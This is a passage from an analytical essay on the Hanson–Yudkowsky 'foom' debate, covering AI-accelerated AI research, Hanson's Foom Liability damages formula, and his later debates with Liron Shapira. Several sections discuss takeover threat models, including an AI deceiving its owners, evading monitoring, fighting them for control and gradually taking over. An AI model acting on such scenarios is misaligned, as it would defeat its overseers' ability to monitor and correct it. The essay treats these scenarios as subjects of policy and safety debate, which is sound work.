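The verdict on timelines is probably too generous to Yudkowsky, at least for what he said in the debate, which was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". The verdict on selling output has held up better. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Hanson's imaginary UberTool kept its tools to itself until it was ready to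 take over most industries, but the real companies sell access to theirs, partly to pay for more compute. They also keep some stronger models for their own use.

### Yudkowsky's verdict on himself

Yudkowsky thinks the reviewer's conclusion is backwards. In 2021 he judged that AI had departed from Hanson's view even more than he himself had argued it would. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to begin generalising, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute.

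But Yudkowsky conceded that he could now imagine AI reaching human level or a bit beyond without recursive self-improvement, the mechanism he had told Hanson would make fast gains possible. He also found it more plausible than before that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began.

The power of compute is an odd point to count against Hanson, who had stressed hardware more than Yudkowsky had. And a simple design that generalises well is weak evidence on whether one project will leave the others behind. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Clara Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. It has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier doubts this,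 because continuous progress would give people more than one chance to learn how to control AI.

In a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky said that AI might improve for some time because developers make it bigger and train it for longer. He holds much more firmly that an AI above some threshold could make itself superintelligent. Years of steady scaling are compatible with both claims.

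The outcomes of the side predictions have weakened some of Yudkowsky's particular reasons for expecting a local takeoff, such as incompatible designs and tiny hardware needs. They don't show how strongly an AI above his threshold would improve itself, because nobody has observed one. The scores are also open to dispute. One reader of the 2023 essay remarked that a prediction may have been astrology if people still seriously dispute how it turned out once its time has passed.

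### AI that does AI research

By late 2026 there was more direct evidence about the feedback loop, as AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 handed entire files to coding agents.

The tasks that AI can do alone have also grown longer. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the tests to far longer tasks and to more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

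A steady doubling of the time horizon need not mean a steady gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

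AI is weaker at deciding what research to do. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on work like this because success, for example at choosing a new research direction, is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

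Despite these weaknesses, AI may already be speeding up AI research considerably. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

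Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would mean for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. An AI's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

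speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With the same compute, labour must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The tenfold gain in labour recalls Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips. But here it only doubles the rate of progress, much as Haggstrom suspected when he wrote that experiments and equipment would hold back an AI that could think faster. Cotra worries that the gain will compound, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,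 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an explosion is near, points out that Anthropic's chart still showed 0% of work at the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that is hard to specify, such as what has to happen between tasks. He cites software development as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

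None of this is local in the sense that Yudkowsky meant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's. There are fewer competitors than the dozens Hanson expected in a race to build ems, but their leads are short, as he predicted. Those leads may grow. If one company doubled its pace while its rivals kept to the old one, its lead would grow each year by a year's progress at the old pace. It isn't clear from METR's data whether this is happening. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, but this may only be because some companies tune their models to benchmarks more closely than others.

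### Naam and Byrnes on what could still happen

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. This loosely corresponds to a value between 0.1 and 0.2 for what Yudkowsky in 2008 called k, the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The further gains from an improvement would then total at most a quarter of the original gain, as with the optimizing compiler that soon runs out of savings.

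Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment, and one of his reasons was that he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's figures count against that, at least at Anthropic. In November he had new evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Data from inside OpenAI and Google gave far shorter time horizons on real work than the benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Nobody in 2008 knew how to measure the strength of the loop. People now estimate it from data, but their estimates still lead to opposite conclusions.

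Steven Byrnes thinks foom could happen even if Naam is right about today's AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent but that some other kind of AI will. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet has allowed people to farm, do science and build rockets without any redesign. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He guesses that whoever finds it could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take zero to thirty person-years of research. That would be a sudden local takeoff, and it wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, so Naam's calculation doesn't apply.

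One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn up years after they could have, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He adds that an idea can be fairly simple and still hard to find, like the many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Another objection is that language models will find the new kind of AI themselves, so the discovery could come from the leading labs instead of a basement. Byrnes expects them to help only as Google and other research tools have always helped. Even if he is wrong, he is more concerned with what happens after the discovery than with who or what makes it.

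The brain shows that a general and efficient learning algorithm is possible. It is weaker evidence that the last stretch of research would be so short, or that the result would need so little from the rest of the world. People spend about two decades learning what others already know before they can do much science, and Hanson stressed this kind of dependence. Byrnes doesn't defend his hardware estimate in the essay, and he offers his research estimate as a guess. Still, the steady progress of language models can't refute him, since he would expect the same progress until someone finds the algorithm. He will have been wrong if language models themselves reach superintelligence, and he thinks we'll find out quite soon.

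## Robin Hanson's views on AI after the debate

After Yudkowsky left in early 2009, Hanson wrote Overcoming Bias alone for three years. In 2012 he wanted more time to write a book, so Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him as co-bloggers. By 2013 he had changed his work habits, and the site became his personal blog again. He later moved it to Substack. AI was now one subject among many for him, and he felt that the people who worried about it had stopped answering him. Hanson (2022) complained in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that the conversation had become much larger, but "I seem no longer part of it".

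### Ems first, and other AI in a century or more

Hanson spent years working out what would follow if ems, or computer emulations of human brains, came before other human-level AI. Making an em requires a detailed scan of a brain, good models of its cells and a fast enough computer, but no theory of intelligence. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which ems do nearly all the work. On the Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he compared the book to science fiction without a plot.

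Hanson expected other kinds of AI to take much longer. Whenever he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human level. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 post, he guessed that the area he knew best, which deals with probabilities, had come 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that most of the researchers he asked also said less than 10%, and that the only one who saw any acceleration worked in the slowest-moving subfield.

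A straight-line forecast like this assumes that current trends continue for centuries. One reading of the answers gives 372 years. If computing power kept doubling every two years for that long, it would grow by a factor of about 10^56, and it is hard to believe that human-level AI needs anything close to that increase.

Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away in September 2019, when he spoke to researchers for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Much of his case rested on innovation coming mostly from many small advances rather than a few large ones. If human-level AI depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, with an average wait of two centuries, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it next year, which he agreed would be high enough to justify preparing now. But if AI needs a great many small advances, and researchers are at most halfway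 through them, the rest will almost certainly not arrive in the next five years. His evidence was that most innovation happens through small advances. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the few most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations.

AI researchers usually estimated that human-level AI was forty or fifty years away. Hanson discounted this because they gave dates about twice as far off when asked how soon most people would lose their jobs, though the two questions should have similar answers. He thought people were overconfident about anything abstract and distant.

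He also thought it was too early to work on the dangers. He said that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much about nuclear war or social media addiction, and that founding a field to study them would have been silly. He worried that after years of premature warnings, the public would ignore the real one.

Hanson's estimate has held up poorly as a forecast of what AI can do. He told AI Impacts that experienced researchers pretty uniformly said they were not close, and seven years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. The estimate has held up better by Hanson's preferred measure, the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people.

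### The 2023 restatements

Chatbots made AI a central topic of the blog again. Early in 2023 Hanson restated his position in a post that Liron Shapira, who is much more worried about AI, quoted at length in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Hanson still expected a new growth mode, now "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. He was less definite than before about the cause, but thought it would most likely be AI, perhaps as ems or perhaps in a stranger form.

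By 2023, Hanson had not changed his mind about foom. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for the magazine Quillette that year, he argued that foom leads to disaster only if a series of unlikely things all happen. An AI trying to improve itself must find a far faster method than any before it. The method must work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working while the AI's abilities grow by many orders of magnitude, and the project behind the AI must keep the method secret from everyone else. The AI must also become an agent with plans of its own instead of a tool. Its goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice, or fail to act, until they can no longer stop it. Hanson put the probability of all this at much less than 1%.

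Hanson thought the owners' failure was especially unlikely. Large organisations make most AIs and test and monitor them closely, because testing is cheap and the organisations are liable for the harm and embarrassment their products cause. An AI might behave well in ordinary situations and deceive people when it could get away with it. Hanson wrote that an employee might do the same, which is why firms test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change.

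Shapira first objected to the method of extrapolating from economic history. He wrote that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out what the explosion does, and nobody would care that it was much faster than past economic transitions. The only rule he could see for when to extrapolate was to work out the mechanism and then keep the trend if it agreed. He also thought a superintelligent AI could build its own economy, so the limits that usually stop one firm from outgrowing the world would not apply.

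Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira was assuming what he had to prove. An AI becomes far more capable than its rivals only after it fooms, so its superintelligence cannot explain why nobody noticed the early stages. This is a good reply to many versions of the story. But another commenter pointed out that developers could miss the early stages even without a superintelligence, because they had no agreed measure of the qualities that would make a model dangerous, and nothing that automatically stopped training when a model developed them. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if customers became unhappy. That would expose a product that works badly, but not an AI that pleased its customers until it was strong enough to stop pleasing them.

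### Foom Liability and job-loss insurance

In *Foom Liability*, also from 2023, Hanson looked for a rule that would do a lot of good if foom is likely and little damage if it isn't, so that policy would not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own.

His proposal relies on near misses. He reasoned that because so much has to go wrong at once for an AI to kill everyone, there should be many cases in which only part of it goes wrong. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape from its owners without being capable enough to do lasting damage. If owners have to pay for these cases, and pay more the closer a case comes to catastrophe, they will take precautions that also make catastrophe less likely.

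The proposal combines three existing legal tools. After a car accident, courts generally ask whether the driver was careful enough. It is hard to say how much care is enough with dynamite or a pet tiger, so the law uses strict liability, under which the owner pays for any harm however careful they were. Hanson wanted strict liability for AI too. He added punitive damages because some harmful acts go unpunished, and larger penalties for the rest would compensate for that. Because the harm could exceed a company's assets, he would also require companies to carry insurance, to prove in advance that they could pay.

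The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N.

D is the amount owed and H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers choose M, which is a sum of money greater than zero, and F, which is a number greater than one. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it
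- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose that M is $1 million and F is 2 (Hanson left both open). Each further condition then doubles the bill.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if H is $10 million | Damages if H is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | $1 million |
| Three | $88 million | $8 million |
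| All eight | about $2.8 billion | $256 million |

The last column shows why the formula includes M. An AI that deceived its owners, fought them for control and lost might do almost no damage. Without M, its owners would then owe almost nothing, but Hanson wants them to pay heavily for such near misses.

In a note added in June 2024, Hanson wrote that the victims should receive "not much more than D" and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. D is the whole payment, so he presumably meant H, the harm suffered. If victims could receive all of D, someone who suffered $10 million of harm could collect $2.8 billion, and people might try to be harmed by dangerous AIs to get the money.

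Yudkowsky said of the rule that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. That is a large condition, but he and Hanson rarely agree on any AI policy. Peter McCluskey, an early contributor to the blog, at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI. After thinking it over, he supported it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt.

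Some of the conditions would be hard to prove in court. Theft leaves a victim who can complain, but there is no standard test for whether an AI's values have changed greatly, and at F = 2 that one condition could account for half the damages. The larger weakness is that the proposal depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. Hanson expects them because he expects progress to be gradual. If an AI went from harmless to unstoppable in one step, its owners would have had no warning from earlier cases, and no one would survive to sue them.

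Hanson was more worried that machines might suddenly take most jobs, since most people own little besides their ability to earn a wage. He did not trust governments to fund a basic income by taxing local AI companies, because the new wealth might be in other countries. He proposed insurance backed by assets around the world instead. Someone could split a $100 share in a global index fund into two certificates. One becomes the share if, by a set date, the proportion of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, and the other becomes the share if it doesn't. Together they are always worth as much as the share, so anyone can split one without risk. Workers would buy the first certificate, which might cost only a few dollars, and investors would buy the other. The prices would also reflect how likely traders thought the event was.

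Hanson calculated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But $300 is the fair price for a single payment of $30,000, one year's wages, and someone who permanently lost their job would need many times that. The assets backing the insurance might grow enormously in an AI economy, which would reduce the shortfall. Hanson has promoted the idea for years and says that nobody he knows who worries about AI has taken it up.

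### The 2024 debate with Liron Shapira

Hanson and Shapira argued for two hours on Shapira's podcast in 2024. Shapira wanted to continue the 2008 debate because he thought Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again. Shapira tracks how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them, and he thought both were rising fast. Hanson tracks the share of the economy's work that machines do, and said it was "not at all crazy" that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

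Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% by multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions, much like the steps he had listed in 2023. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. Shapira called this a known trick, because anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He said he could list everything that has to go right for AI to be safe and get a small probability of safety too.

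The result depends heavily on whether the assumptions are independent. To illustrate with figures that neither man proposed, if the first assumption, very rapid self-improvement, is 50% likely, and each of the others is 90% likely once the ones before it hold, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Hanson accepted the logic and asked what underlying event would make all the steps happen together. In commentary he published after the debate, Shapira answered that the rapid improvement itself would. He argued that an AI that had gained many orders of magnitude in ability, and whose goals differed from ours, would probably already have got past whoever was monitoring it.

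They also disagreed about why humans took over the planet. Hanson credited culture, which he described as the ability to copy useful behaviour from others. He said the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention. Shapira argued in his commentary that if so, a single giant AI should grow explosively, because an innovation could spread from one part of it to another in under a millisecond. During the debate he asked whether someone using Hanson's methods a million years ago would have seen humans coming. Hanson thought such a person might have noticed early culture and predicted some acceleration, though not the sudden jumps. He expected the next acceleration to take about five years rather than a weekend, which would leave time to see it.

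### Takeover without foom

Critics of Hanson's later position mostly reply that AI could take control even if progress is gradual. Shapira wrote in his commentary that his fear did not depend on a particular speed, and that years or even decades would be fast enough unless people learned to align AI in time. He compared humanity to tigers, which had decades of warning during the Industrial Revolution but would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. Hanson answered that tigers had no way to monitor threats or coordinate against them, whereas people have institutions for doing both.

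Paul Christiano had made another argument of this kind by 2019. Hanson took him to be saying that agency problems, in which someone hired to act for you serves their own interests instead, become much worse when the agent is very smart. Hanson told AI Impacts that the research on agency problems does not show this. Christiano replied that he had not been describing an agency problem, which baffled Hanson. Christiano said he was worried about the redistribution of wealth, but Hanson could not see why AI would redistribute more wealth than other large social changes, or do it more suddenly.

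In the 2023 essay Hanson accepted much of what these critics predict. He wrote that AIs might gradually come to own a larger share of the world's wealth, because they might be more patient or productive than people, or because owners could not see exactly what their AIs were doing. Humans might live comfortably but no longer be "at the center of running our civilization". Unlike the critics, he did not regard this as a catastrophe if AIs earned their position under the same rules that decide which people are in charge today.

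Hanson thought a violent AI takeover was possible but unlikely. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't, and he said economists attribute this mainly to the threat of punishment, not to kindness. Anyone who joins a revolution like that also has to fear becoming the target of the next one. He expected the same incentives to restrain AIs. He also advised against enslaving any AI that might resent it. AIs would be so easy to copy that their wages would fall to about the cost of running them, so their owners would lose little by freeing them.

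The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks. Workers expect to grow old, and many have retired parents, but no AI expects to become human. The threat of punishment works only while the punishers are strong enough to carry it out, and Hanson himself expects power to shift towards AIs. His better point is that AIs may not act as a group. Clever people have never thought of themselves as a side, though they could presumably overpower everyone else if they united.

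### "AI is Acceleration"

In *AI is Acceleration*, which he seems to have published in February 2026, Hanson argues that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future, which AI only brings sooner. Some of his seven examples are familiar disputes, such as who pays for the power and water that data centres use, or who deserves credit for work done with a new tool. He also writes that life was already moving away from the conditions in which humans evolved, and that any change to our brains or surroundings carries some risk that we stop being conscious. He expects wages to return to subsistence eventually even without AI, once someone finds a way to grow the population as fast as wealth. AI could make that happen sooner and push wages below what a human needs to live, so he again advises people to insure their jobs.

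The most important example is descendants. Ancestors have made great sacrifices for their descendants, even though each generation has become more capable than its living ancestors, changed its values against their wishes and won most of its conflicts with them. Hanson writes that AIs "will literally be descended from us", so we should expect the same from them, and preventing it would take powers that no earlier generation had. In 2023, he had argued that faster cultural change would leave us living alongside human descendants whose values we didn't share. When readers said that such people would still have far more in common with us than an AI would, he thought they couldn't really explain why.

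"Value is Fragile" gives one reason AIs may not resemble human descendants: children inherit boredom, affection and a sense of fairness from evolution, and an AI might not. Hanson can answer that today's AIs inherit a good deal from the human writing they learn from, but that is a claim about how particular AIs turn out, and calling them descendants does not show that it is true. Speed also matters more than the title of his post suggests. Families can adjust if wages fall over three centuries, but people may starve if wages fall in five years, and Hanson's own insurance plan pays out only when the change is sudden.

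Hanson wrote in the same post that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. He does not seem to have published a new date for human-level AI since his estimates of 2012 and 2019, which put it far in the future. His main interest is now cultural drift, his term for how modern cultures change without much pressure to stay adaptive. He thinks this drift could cause civilisations to keep rising and falling. Of the twelve posts that Overcoming Bias lists between 18 September and 26 October 2026, many are about drift or the history of morality, and only one, "Don't Other AIs", has AI in its title.
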